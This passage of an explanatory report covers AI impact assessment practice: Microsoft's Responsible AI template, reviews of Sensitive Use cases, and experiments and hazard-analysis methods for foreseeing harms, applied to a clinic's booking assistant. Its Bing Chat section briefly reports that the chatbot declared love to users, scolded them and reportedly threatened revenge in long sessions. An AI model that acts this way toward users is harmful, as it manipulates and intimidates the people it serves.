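In the guide that Microsoft (2022) published with the template, the work starts with a brainstorm. The team lists every way someone could use the system, "no matter how outlandish they seem at first", and sorts the uses into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuses. The clinic's answers in the main fields might look like this:

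| Field | What the team writes there | The clinic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Uses it is designing and testing for: who, for what task, and where | A patient at home describes a problem and gets an appointment |
| Stakeholders | For each intended use, the people affected, with possible benefits and harms | Patients, receptionists, nurses, relatives who write for someone else |
| Restricted uses | Uses that the law or company policy limits | None on the current list |
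| Unsupported uses | Foreseeable uses it hasn't designed for or evaluated, or advises against | A patient treats a three-week wait as a medical opinion |
| Failures | Predictable errors and what they would do to stakeholders | The assistant books a heart attack as a routine visit |
| Misuse | Deliberate or accidental misuse, and whether it would affect marginalised groups differently | Patients write "chest pain" to get an earlier slot, and others wait longer |
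| Sensitive uses | Yes or no to each of three triggers | Yes, since a wrong answer could delay urgent care |

The guide has ten prompts for finding stakeholders such as end users, malicious actors, bystanders and regulators, and Microsoft tells teams to look for at least one person or group under each. One prompt covers people connected to other stakeholders, such as family members, and could have reminded the clinic of the daughter who writes for her father. Another prompt, "Imagine a very negative news story about the system", is close to a pre-mortem.

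Even the template's routine questions can be useful to reviewers. Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand agency, filled in the *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* for GovGPT, a public chatbot. In the field for languages, the agency listed fluent spoken Māori as something the system might support in the future. A reviewer can see from this entry that Māori speakers would get a poorer service from the first release.

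The most important decisions come when the team sorts the possible uses. Microsoft's worked example is a system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds and managers can schedule shifts. The imaginary team counts both as intended uses. It also considers that insurers might refuse to pay for stays longer than predicted and that staff might turn patients away because the system predicts a full ward, and it classes both of these uses as unsupported.

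The template has a detailed analysis of stakeholders, benefits, harms and fairness, but teams repeat it only for intended uses. The insurers appear only in a shorter part of the form, so the patient with the refused claim is largely out of scope even though someone thought of that case. The guide also narrows the settings, advising teams to think about "the settings your team talks about most often". That keeps the work manageable, since people could use some systems almost anywhere, but teams are most likely to be surprised by uses they don't talk about.

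The list of stakeholders can shrink too. The imaginary team leaves out past patients, whose records trained the system, because the records are anonymous and the running system can't affect those patients. That may be right, but people have sometimes identified patients from anonymous medical records, and with past patients off the list, the form has no row for that risk.

Microsoft does have a check on the sorting. The team compares every use it has thought of, including unsupported uses and misuses, with three triggers for a "Sensitive Use":

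1. The system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, work, education or healthcare.
2. It could cause significant physical or psychological injury.
3. It could restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

If any trigger applies, the team must report the system to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, a central office outside the product team. In the hospital example, the team finds that all its uses are sensitive, so the question of the insurers still goes to a reviewer. The team has less discretion over restricted uses, because the central office writes the list of them and updates it from time to time.

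At the end, the team gathers the harms into one table, matches them with requirements in the Standard, and discusses any that no requirement would reduce. Reviewers then sign the assessment. At a minimum, Microsoft requires the project's manager to verify that the assessment is complete, which does not establish its quality. Microsoft's newer *RAI Assessment Template* states that an assessment "cannot certify or attest to the complete safety or fairness" of a system. The template's stated purposes include producing tasks for the team's work list.

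Teams have to update the 2022 assessment at least once a year, before each new release stage, and whenever they add an intended use. Users can also put a system to new uses without filling in a form.

### Bing Chat

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists the intended uses as finding and summarising search results, refining research through chat, and creating content such as poems and letters.

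Microsoft had done far more testing than the Tay post describes. Starting in late summer 2022, it worked with OpenAI to red team GPT-4 without any added safeguards. A team from several disciplines then ran many rounds of red teaming on Bing itself, and other testers looked for weak points in its features without acting as attackers.

The company also built a way to measure harms in large numbers of conversations. Experts wrote templates for conversations that could turn harmful, a chatbot played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results according to guidelines that staff had checked against human labels. In a podcast, a Microsoft researcher recalled that the existing measurement framework had to expand to cover open-ended text, changing conversations and harms other than unfairness. The written account dates from April 2023, so Microsoft may have added some of this after the launch.

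About a week into the preview, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of users had given the AI's answers a thumbs up. People were also using the chat for "social entertainment" and to explore the world in general, which Microsoft called "something we didn't fully envision". In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone".

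Microsoft offered two explanations. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the person writing to it. The company thought most users would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting.

Journalists described the same behaviour in stronger terms. GeekWire reported that the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose found a conversation with the chatbot so unsettling that he couldn't sleep afterwards. SupplyChainBrain described other exchanges in which the chatbot declared its love, scolded users for being disrespectful and suggested that it might be sentient.

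On 17 February, Microsoft limited each session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. A turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft had reported trouble in sessions three times as long as the new limit. TweakTown's *Microsoft 'neutered' Bing Chat after its AI threatened to carry out revenge* quotes the company as saying that long sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". Five days after setting the limits, Microsoft added the chatbot to its smartphone apps, still with a waiting list (Associated Press, 2023).

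Microsoft had at least partly failed to imagine that people would chat with a search engine for company, if "didn't fully envision" means what it seems to mean. The long sessions, by contrast, seem to have been untested. Microsoft knew that people would hold conversations of many turns, and its own account of the testing discusses them, but its testers didn't usually talk to Bing for as long as its keenest users, some of whom kept going for two hours.

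A better list of uses might have connected the two problems. An entry such as "lonely or curious people will chat to it all evening" would have made the need for very long test sessions obvious. Microsoft names metrics for harmful content, attempts to get round the safeguards, and answers that the search results don't support. These could also miss a chatbot that is merely hostile or declares love to users. This evidence doesn't show that a warning was overruled before either release, though a company would be unlikely to admit that on its own blog.

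Microsoft said in its defence that it had opened a limited preview to find unusual uses. This is reasonable up to a point, because no group of testers is as varied as a large public, and the waiting list limited how many people met the problem before the company responded. In 2016, Lee had similarly written that building AI well means working with many people, "often in public forums". But a preview reveals a harm only after someone has experienced it. That may be acceptable when a search engine is rude, but it would be a poor way for the clinic to learn how patients describe heart attacks.

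### Why people rarely look ahead

People filling in an assessment form can only record what they have the time and freedom to consider. For *"That's important, but..."*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at ten North American institutions. All had built systems as part of their research, nine had released something to the public, and nine worked mainly on AI or closely related subjects. They generally thought considering unintended consequences was important, but they rarely did it. They had no formal process for it, and academia rewarded them for making progress and publishing quickly.

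Do and colleagues also point out that people often use "unintended" as though it meant "unforeseen", although someone can foresee a consequence without intending it. Lee apologised for Tay's "unintended" tweets, but readers can't tell from that word alone whether anyone at Microsoft had foreseen them.

Industry researchers also have to deal with other people turning their work into products. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 industry researchers for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*. The researchers' relationship with product teams was one of four factors that shaped whether and how they dealt with possible harms. The others were a culture that put innovation and speed first, misconceptions about societal impact, and too little support for doing assessments. For example, a researcher's detailed description of how a speech model fails on some accents protects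 nobody if a product team puts the model in an emergency call centre without reading it.

Barocas and Wortman Vaughan work at Microsoft Research, and Deng was an intern there during the study. They described these obstacles in print almost three years after Microsoft published its template. The three also designed a template specifically for researchers, with help from the 25 participants and 16 people with experience in impact assessments or responsible computing. They tested it for a week with 15 interns at a large American technology company and found both strengths and limitations.

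Both sets of interviews are now dated, and neither can show how common the obstacles were, because the researchers chose small samples to learn about people's reasons. Later work gives little sign that the obstacles have gone away. In the 2026 review of 161 studies, staff still often lacked training and support. Govers and colleagues report that researchers have done little to test structured brainstorming as a way to assess AI's impacts.

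### Reviews in 2026

Microsoft has since moved more of the decision away from individual teams. It developed a central process for evaluating and approving generative AI releases, according to its *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly*. Its website still lists the 2022 guide and template under *Tools and practices*, but the company has rewritten the Standard they were based on.

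Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the new version, in which some core requirements always apply and others depend on the scenario, such as AI agents or the most advanced models. One set covers open-ended conversation with systems that remember their users. Teams must use techniques to prevent humanlike behaviour and set boundaries that help people avoid emotional entanglement. These requirements address a kind of conversation that Microsoft hadn't fully envisioned in 2023, when people chatted to Bing for entertainment.

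The three triggers for a Sensitive Use review are essentially the same as in 2022, although Microsoft seems to read them broadly. For example, it reviewed Copilot Cowork, an assistant that can send emails and arrange meetings, because the product could act on a user's behalf, even though none of the triggers mentions this. Microsoft also has a separate programme for examining new capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover.

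Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The reviews average about ten per working day, so most can't involve a long debate. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software sends them the relevant requirements. A wrong answer could therefore exclude a harm from the review before any expert sees the project. The company says it has added quality checks to this step.

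The risk level also affects who does the testing. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), an independent red team manually attacks high-risk systems, while the developers of other products generally test their own. The company's totals count cases, not how often a review changed a product. Some reviews have stopped a product from going ahead. For example, Biometric Update reports that Microsoft turned down a California police department's request for real-time facial recognition.

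One case in the 2026 report resembles the clinic's problem. Copilot Health uses people's medical records and data from wearable devices to answer their health questions. Before its release in May 2026, a Sensitive Use review identified the risk that users would leave out something important. For example, someone might report a sore calf without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, which a doctor would want to know about because of the danger of a blood clot.

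The team had the system ask follow-up questions, and members of the public and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. Microsoft then released it only to selected American adults, the group it had studied in its user research. In this account, someone imagined the harm, the team put it in scope, and evaluators tested the product, which are three of the steps at which teams lose track of harms. But Microsoft chose this example, and the product had been out for only a few months. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) argues that organisations must watch and correct their systems in use, "not just assess them before deployment".

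## Experiments in listing harms, with and without AI help

Microsoft's guide asks teams to start with a brainstorm, and anyone can now ask a language model for ideas too. A few studies have examined the resulting lists. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), classroom teams each filled in one of three prominent assessment forms for an imaginary product, either a general-purpose video chatbot or a version that interviewed job candidates. The forms showed some potential to help people imagine harms and reduce them. In the summer of 2025, Govers and colleagues made a more direct comparison by varying how teams brainstormed and whether they had an AI tool, then paying outsiders to rate the results.

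### Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping

The researchers started with 30 structured methods and chose two that companies already use in risk software. The Futures Wheel follows chains of consequences:

1. The team writes a trend in the middle of a board, such as "Chatbot companions will become mainstream".
2. It asks what happens next, and adds an answer only if everyone agrees that it is plausible.
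3. It draws a ring round these answers and asks what each of them would lead to. It then repeats this for a third ring, so the wheel runs from near consequences to distant ones.
4. It colours each consequence as good, bad or neutral, adds related benefits and risks, and groups them.
5. It proposes a mitigation for each risk, which has to be something that the company, public officials or users could reasonably do.

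At the clinic, the trend might be "Most clinics let an assistant book appointments". In the first ring, patients describe their symptoms in writing. In the second, they tell each other that "chest pain" gets an early slot. In the third, nurses stop taking those words seriously, and a patient who is having a heart attack has to wait. A team that looked only at the assistant's errors would probably miss this harm, because it comes from how people adapt to the assistant.

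Requiring everyone to agree keeps out silly ideas, but it also lets one sceptic remove a consequence that only the nurse knows enough to foresee. In a pre-mortem, the nurse would have written that consequence down alone and read it out.

Empathy Mapping starts from a person:

1. The team chooses someone the system affects. In this study, each team chose two people, one whom members found easy to relate to and one whom they didn't.
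2. It fills in what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels, in that order.
3. It colours and groups the entries and proposes mitigations, as with the wheel.

Suppose the clinic chooses a retired builder who hates making a fuss. He sees a poster telling him to use the assistant. He says "it's only indigestion", and types that. He hears from his wife that he looks grey, thinks the doctor has sicker people to see, and feels frightened. The assistant receives only what he types, so the map shows how it could offer him a routine visit. Like the card game Judgment Call, the map has people speak for somebody who isn't in the room, but it also covers what that person would never put in a review.

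### From five design workshops to ten tests

Govers and colleagues first held five workshops with 28 people to design the AI tool. Two groups worked without AI and described what help they would have liked. Three more tried an early version, which offered an idea of its own every few minutes. Participants found the interruptions intrusive, and one called them "patronising".

The final version, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, helped only when asked. It could give a hint of a few words, suggest or refine a risk, sort the notes into groups, or look up real incidents similar to the team's ideas.

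The test consisted of ten workshops with 54 new participants. Six teams worked on Salieri, an imaginary companion chatbot for emotional support. Two used the Futures Wheel, two used Empathy Mapping and two had a blank board, and one team in each pair had the AI tool. The other four teams worked on ArcLight, an imaginary system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. They used only the Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping, again with and without AI.

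Five people then rated every idea. They came from a pool of 90 online workers who used AI at least three times a week and had jobs in law or AI engineering.

On the chatbot, the AI-assisted teams listed 242 "impacts" and the other teams 163, an increase of 48%. That total includes benefits and mitigations as well as risks:

- Benefits rose from 29 to 68.
- Mitigations rose from 54 to 78.
- Risks rose from 80 to 96, or by 20%.

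About half of the 79 extra ideas were therefore benefits of the product. For a team that wants a longer list of harms, 20% is the relevant figure.

The raters also preferred most of what the AI-assisted chatbot teams wrote. They rated these teams' risks as more plausible than those from the teams without AI (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5), more severe (3.56 against 3.30 out of 5) and more likely to occur (4.83 against 4.40 out of 7). They also rated the mitigations as more effective (3.67 against 3.40 out of 5). The risks were barely more creative, scoring 1.89 against 1.87 out of 3 for being specific to the product and 1.83 against 1.80 for novelty. The only clear gain in creativity was in the novelty of the benefits, which scored 2.02 against 1.90.

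For the kidney system, AI help made little difference to quality. Risks listed with AI scored 3.51 for severity and 3.70 for plausibility, compared with 3.53 and 3.65 without it. The AI-assisted teams' risks were somewhat more specific to the system (1.96 against 1.75), and their mitigations looked a little more effective (3.85 against 3.68). The benefits they listed were slightly less specific.

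Govers and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the number of ideas about the kidney system. In the text, they report 22% more impacts with AI, but the counts in their results table add up to 138 with AI and 98 without, which is 41% more. The 22% figure matches only the increase in benefits, from 27 to 33, so it may come from that row alone.

Neither percentage describes the harms very well, because risks rose only from 42 without AI to 46 with it, while mitigations roughly doubled, from 29 to 59. The AI-assisted kidney teams were also larger. Judging by the participants' details, those teams had 14 members in total and the other two had 11, so the average was about ten ideas per person with AI and nine without.

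### One team for each combination

The participants' details also show that each combination of product, method and AI condition had only one team. If the Futures Wheel team with AI listed more risks than the one without, the reason may be the tool, or that the team included two people who tend to come up with many ideas. The experiment's design provides no way to tell which explanation is right.

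The statistical tests don't solve this, because they draw on many individual ratings from very few teams. If the tool made no difference, and each AI-assisted team had an even chance of beating its counterpart on some measure, all three AI-assisted chatbot teams would still win one time in eight, and both kidney teams one time in four. So even if every AI-assisted team on a topic won, that would be weak evidence about the next team to use the tool.

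This problem is more than theoretical, because the study also found that fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI. If that holds for the chatbot teams, their members wrote more than 181 of the 242 ideas themselves, compared with 163 from the teams without AI. The tool's hints may have helped people think of ideas, as its designers intended, or those teams may have written more anyway.

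Govers and colleagues conclude that AI helps more with a familiar product than with a specialised one. This is plausible, but their experiment can't establish it. Nobody in the AI-assisted kidney teams worked in or studied health sciences, so the teams had no one from the field to correct the tool's suggestions or build on them. The raters weren't chosen for medical knowledge either, and may not have recognised a good point about transplants. The experiment also used GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models. We don't yet know how much a strong model would help a team of two transplant surgeons and a nurse.

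The researchers recruited people individually so that existing relationships wouldn't affect the results. This makes the teams easier to compare, but it leaves out much of what happens in a company. No participant had a manager in the room or a launch date to meet, and none had built the product. A real team might include someone who knows that the waiting-list data is a month old and someone senior who doesn't want to discuss it.

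Instructions can also narrow a list. In the design workshops, the researchers asked for risks that a developer team could realistically address, described in enough detail for another developer to act on. They gave "mental health" as an example of a risk that is too vague and "sycophantic relationships with the companion" as one that is specific enough. These instructions are good for getting usable entries, but they give people a reason to leave out any harm that no developer could fix, including one that would be grounds for not building the product.

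### Calmer teams, fewer questions

After the workshop, people who had worked on the chatbot with AI help felt less anxious about being responsible for such a system than those who had worked without it (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5). They also felt more in control, more confident about assessing its risks, and more comfortable using it themselves or recommending it to a close friend or relative (2.74 against 1.97). Govers and colleagues count all these differences as improvements.

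Some of it may be, since people who feel overwhelmed by a list of risks are unlikely to do much about it. But in the pre-mortem experiments, a fall in confidence counted as a sign that the method was working. Here, the teams that listed more risks, and risks that raters judged more severe, became more willing to recommend the product.

One explanation is that these teams had also listed more than twice as many benefits and more mitigations. A participant said the exercise highlighted that "engineers and developers are trying hard to mitigate potential risks". But Salieri had no engineers, and the mitigations were only notes on a board. A team reassured by measures nobody has built yet may be more willing to go ahead despite a warning from a later test. The study didn't follow participants long enough to check this, but it found that their views on whether such a system would need regular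 oversight were about the same with and without AI help.

Time pressure is the other concern. Teams mostly turned to the tool when they had run out of ideas or were running out of time, and one participant reported that people under pressure became "less critical of what the tool said". This is only one person's remark, and the researchers didn't measure how often teams accepted a bad suggestion. The risk is still worth planning for, because teams are most likely to want help at the end of a meeting, when it is hardest for them to check it. The tool marked AI-written notes with a symbol, so teams could review them later.

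The researchers also noticed that the risks people came up with themselves were more systemic and longer-term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. They base this on reading the ideas and give no counts. If it's right, a team that starts with the AI's suggestions may spend its time on the model's errors and never consider harms such as nurses no longer believing patients. Most participants preferred to write down their own ideas first anyway.

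### Tools for one developer

Many AI products now begin with one person typing instructions to a language model, without a meeting. *Farsight* (2024) was an early attempt to reach that person. The researchers first interviewed ten Google employees who wrote such instructions. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while they worked, compared with three of the four who had it.

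The tool they built sits beside the window where the developer types instructions. It compares these instructions with news reports in an incident database, a public collection of reported cases in which AI systems caused harm, and displays the closest matches. A language model then proposes ways people might use the product, the people each use could affect, and possible harms to them. The developer can edit these proposals in a branching diagram, adding a use or deleting a harm that makes no sense. For the clinic's developer, a branch might run from "books appointments" to "relatives who write for someone else" to "a daughter guesses how bad her father's pain is".

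In an evaluation with 42 people, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool. Testing this is useful because developers can apply what they learn to their next product, whereas a list written by the tool covers only the current one. Participants also shifted their attention from the model to its users, and thought more about people affected indirectly and about harms that lead to further harms. But the tool doesn't help with mitigation, so developers still have to work out how to address the harms they find.

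*Farsight* builds on AHA!, which Zana Buçinca and colleagues described in 2023. AHA! starts from a planned use of an AI system, usually a system that sorts or labels things. A language model lists the people the system could affect, then writes short vignettes in which the system fails one of them. If the clinic entered "sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine", a vignette might describe a mother whose message about her baby's fever is marked routine.

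*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) groups AHA! with tools that do their structured reasoning internally and give people finished examples. This saves time but gives developers less practice in finding harms. Buçinca and colleagues evaluated AHA! by interviewing responsible-AI researchers, who can judge whether its vignettes are sensible. Their opinions don't show whether the tool would help an ordinary developer produce a better list of harms.

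### Measuring breadth

A tool could also give developers material to think with and leave them to identify the harms themselves. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried this with short stories. A language model takes an idea for a health product, acts out a scene between the people involved, and condenses it into about five sentences. In one story, a student who is thinking about suicide smiles through a video call with a therapist. Software that reads faces reports a low risk of depression, and the therapist skips the questions about self-harm and offers time-management tips.

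The researchers divided 45 people, mostly from technical fields, into three groups of 15. Everyone had to describe at least two good and two bad ways an AI system might be used. One group started right after a tutorial. Another first read two stories about a product, one good and one bad. The last group first discussed such stories with experts simulated by a language model. Two people then sorted the harms into 17 types.

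The groups listed almost the same number of harms: 62 without stories, 69 with stories, and 68 with stories and discussion. But the first group covered 7 types of harm, the second covered 10, and the third covered all 17.

Counting types treats one that comes up once the same as one that comes up twenty times, so the researchers also calculated Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a list is spread:

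H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Here p₁ is the share of harms of the first type, p₂ the share of the second, and so on. Suppose the clinic lists eight harms: four about privacy, two about wrong advice, one about lost access and one about stereotyping. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so H = (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75. Two harms of each type would give 2, the maximum for four types. If all eight were about privacy, H would be 0.

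In the study, entropy rose from 2.329 without stories to 2.927 with stories and 3.701 with stories and discussion. The maximum for 17 types is about 4.09. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common types that would produce it, which rises from 5 to about 7.6 and then 13.

This is a large difference, and a health developer could easily overlook some of the added harms. Economic loss, cultural harms and violence aided by technology appeared only in the discussion group. But a list can score better on entropy after losing genuine harms. If the clinic crosses out two of its four privacy harms, H rises from 1.75 to about 1.92.

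Something similar happened in the study. Harms to health or well-being fell from 20 in the group without stories to 11 in the discussion group, privacy violations from 14 to 8, and loss of a service or its benefits from 15 to 10. These three types made up 79% of the harms listed without stories. (The paper's abstract attributes that 79% to privacy and well-being alone, but those two add up to 55%.) For a health product, listing fewer harms to health isn't obviously an improvement. The group without stories may have listed the same harms repeatedly, in which case the shorter list left out nothing of value, but we can't determine that from a measure of breadth.

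Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the range of harms and not whether they were correct, severe or useful to act on. There are other reasons for caution:

- The instructions for generating the scenarios behind the stories specifically ask for stereotyped predictions and neglected cultural context. When readers then listed cultural harms, they may have been repeating the hint.
- The discussion group's sessions lasted 45 to 55 minutes, against 30 to 45 for the group without stories, and its tutorial had extra slides on using stories to think about harms.
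- The two people who sorted the harms agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Different sorting would change the entropy.
- The significance tests produced t-values in the hundreds, which is implausible for 45 people. They probably reflect how many times the computer resampled the data.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 150 participants simulated by a language model and found the same pattern. This result adds little evidence, because it mainly shows how a model responds to text written by a model.

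### Retrieving what has already gone wrong

Stories can suggest harms that have never happened, but a sceptical manager can dismiss them for that reason. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) instead looks for past incidents that could happen again in a new product. The tool draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public record of AI controversies, and 10,443 products from the website Product Hunt.

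GPT-4o first describes each product and incident by eight features: the technology, the type of model, the field, the setting, the scale, the intended users, how people interact with it and what it produces. The tool then scores every incident against the developer's product:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × similarity + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 if they don't. The βs are weights learned from examples, "similarity" compares the wording of the two descriptions, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The developer sees the five incidents with the highest scores. A language model describes how each might recur and suggests mitigations.

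None of the eight features records what went wrong or whom it hurt. A match on technology is worth 1.178 points and a match on field 1.058, so a hospital system that matched the clinic's assistant on only those two features would get 2.24 points before the wording is counted. A bank's chatbot that matched on technology, scale (0.940) and setting (0.859) would score higher, at 2.98, even if the hospital's system had missed a heart attack and the chatbot had only quoted the wrong interest rate.

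Participants in a later user study noticed such gaps, and Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including the type of harm, the way the system failed and the vulnerable groups affected.

To test the tool, they compared its recommendations with those of a simpler method based only on wording. For an email marketing product, the tool recommended a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The simpler method recommended one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a user. A judge preferred the tool's recommendation in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For products that appeared after the training data ended, the figure was 128 of 150 (85.3%), so the method did not become noticeably worse within twenty months. With the extra features, the tool won 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%).

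However, GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and it had also described the products and incidents and rated the 50,000 pairs from which the tool learned its weights. A high win rate therefore shows mainly that the tool had learned what GPT-4o rates as relevant. One of the researchers judged 50 comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is reassuring but not an independent check. The rise to 91.4% is also hard to interpret, because the researchers changed both the features and the judging criteria, and based both changes on the same participants' comments.

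The user study involved 21 people with some experience of AI. Each drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used the tool, and revised the diagram if they wanted to. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 scales, including clarity and confidence. The study had no control group, so an hour of thinking about risks without the tool might have had a similar effect. The participants' comments about the incidents are more informative. One participant had started with "a gut feeling" and found that the incidents and their sources made it possible to justify a rating. In a company, that may matter as much as finding a new harm, because colleagues are less likely to dismiss a harm that has already happened elsewhere.

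### More harms, more kinds and the right ones

These studies judged lists in different ways. Govers and colleagues counted ideas and asked strangers to rate them. Zhao and colleagues measured how many kinds of harm people thought of, and Tang and colleagues asked a language model which past incident was more relevant. None checked whether the lists contained the harms a product would later cause.

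A team can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the clinic lists forty harms, all about leaked messages. That list is long but has an entropy of zero. A second list has ten harms of ten different kinds, from carbon emissions to stereotyping, and scores very well for breadth. A third has only three harms, but one is that a patient describes a heart attack as indigestion. The clinic needs the third list most. But nobody can be sure during the workshop which kind of list they have, so it makes sense to want length and breadth as well.

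Rating risks for plausibility doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. In the Futures Wheel workshops on the chatbot, raters found risks less plausible the further they were from the centre (3.69 in the first ring, 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third), while severity stayed about the same. A team that kept only its most plausible risks would tend to cut the outer ring, where it had worked through how people might adapt to the product. Some of those risks deserve to be cut, but others may seem far-fetched only because they take three steps to explain.

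A better test would check teams' lists against a real product's history, as Gallop's panel did with the torpedo. For teams with AI help, the language model's training data may include that history. If a team asked about a chatbot like Tay, the model could reproduce accounts of what happened instead of predicting it. The experiment would therefore need a product whose troubles came to light after the model's training data ended, and a tool without web access. It would also need several teams in each condition.

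## Hazard analysis applied to an image generator

In the experiments on listing harms, people started from a trend, a person, a story or a past incident. Safety engineers instead start from the system's parts and ask the same few questions about each one. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried this on models that generate images from written descriptions. They used two established methods without adapting them to social or ethical harms, to see whether the standard versions would find such harms.

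The researchers, from McGill University and Google Research, held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who had built or evaluated image generators or managed their release. The lead author, not these participants, did the analysis, spending 10 to 12 hours on each method at each of three stages, and three co-authors commented on drafts. The stages were preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters in a public demo, and a filmmaker using that demo to sketch scenes for a client.

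### Six filters and 22 failures

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s. It goes like this:

1. List the steps of a process, or the functions of a system's parts.
2. For each one, list the ways it can go wrong, called failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur.
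5. Find whatever could catch the failure and score detection, with 10 for a failure that people are least likely to notice.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and use it to decide what to fix first.

For the training data, Rismani and colleagues took six filtering steps from the public documentation of Parti, a Google image model. The filters remove sensitive records, adult images and non-English text, among other things. For each filter, they considered what would happen if it did nothing, too little, too much or something unintended. They found 22 failure modes, 12 of them with clear social or ethical consequences.

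One hazard was that the filter for non-English text might also remove English words that are new or used only by certain social groups. A model trained on the remaining text couldn't draw what those words mean, so artists from those groups would find it less useful. The researchers knew of no earlier public discussion of this problem in image generators. A brainstorm could easily miss it, since a language filter looks routine and people worry more about what a filter lets through than about what it removes.

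The researchers found another 14 failure modes in the demo and 11 in the filmmaker's work. For example, a filter built around one group's social norms might work badly for everyone else.

### Who controls what

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a newer method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's view that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems start with unsafe interactions and poor control rather than a broken part. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise argues that an AI system can end in a loss even when every component works properly.

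The method has its own vocabulary:

- A loss is an outcome that somebody affected by the system can't accept, such as a death.
- A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss.
- The control structure is a diagram of who or what directs what. It shows the control actions going down and the feedback coming back up.
- An unsafe control action is an instruction, or a missing instruction, that could lead to a hazard.
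- A loss scenario explains why someone or something would take that unsafe action, for instance because feedback never arrived.

Controllers can be people as well as software. Rismani and colleagues' diagram for the training data included a responsible-AI team, a product team and the automated filters. They listed 22 unsafe control actions, again including the loss of new English words. They also found that the responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. The FMEA had no row for this because it examined the filters, and the delay is not a fault in any of them.

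The analysis found 16 unsafe control actions at the demo stage. One possible cause was that the product team never saw the results from the filter that checks finished images. The analysis found nine more at the filmmaker's stage, including a client who explains too late what the video should contain. Filmmakers who don't use AI have that problem too, so going through a system methodically doesn't keep trivial entries off the list.

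The two methods produced 47 failure modes and 47 unsafe control actions, with some overlap. But nobody held an ordinary brainstorm about the same demo, so the study can't show that one would have found fewer problems. The researchers judged which problems were new by comparing them with published work. They acknowledged that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that haven't happened.

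They also left artists' objections out of their analysis, though these are among the best-known complaints about image generators. Their paper mentions artists who object to developers training models on their work, and others who fear for their income, but the analysis of training data starts after somebody has obtained the source datasets. It is based on six losses, which are creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation, and doesn't mention income or consent. The researchers chose stages for which they had the most information they could share. That is sensible for a study, but a company that did the same would tend to analyse whatever it had already documented.

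### Marking a case as non-urgent

The clinic can try STPA on a single control action, in which its assistant marks a case as non-urgent and offers a routine appointment. The loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting harm because care came too late. Two hazards could lead to it:

- H1: A patient needs urgent care, and no member of staff knows.
- H2: The nurse has more cases than anyone could read in a day, so urgent ones wait.

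In the control structure, the practice manager sets the rules for urgency, the assistant applies them, and the nurse handles the cases the assistant passes on. The assistant's only feedback is what patients type.

The clinic then works through a fixed set of questions. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to breast screening, lists the usual ones: whether a controller could omit an action, take it when it shouldn't, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time.

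| Question | Unsafe control action | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant passes requests for repeat prescriptions to the nurse, whose queue fills up (H2) | After a complaint, the developer made the assistant more cautious, and nobody checked the nurse's workload |
| Wrongly given | It marks a heart attack as non-urgent (H1) | The patient calls it indigestion |
| Too early | It decides after the first message, before the patient adds that the pain has spread to the jaw (H1) | The developer tested it with single long messages, but patients send several short ones |
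| Too late | It waits for an answer that never comes, so the case has no label (H1) | Unlabelled cases appear on nobody's list |
| Lasts too long | A label that was right on Monday still stands on Thursday, when the patient is much worse (H1) | The assistant files new messages under the existing booking without judging them again |
| Stops too soon | The clinic cancels the appointment, the label disappears with it, and nobody rebooks the patient (H1) | The booking system deletes the whole case |

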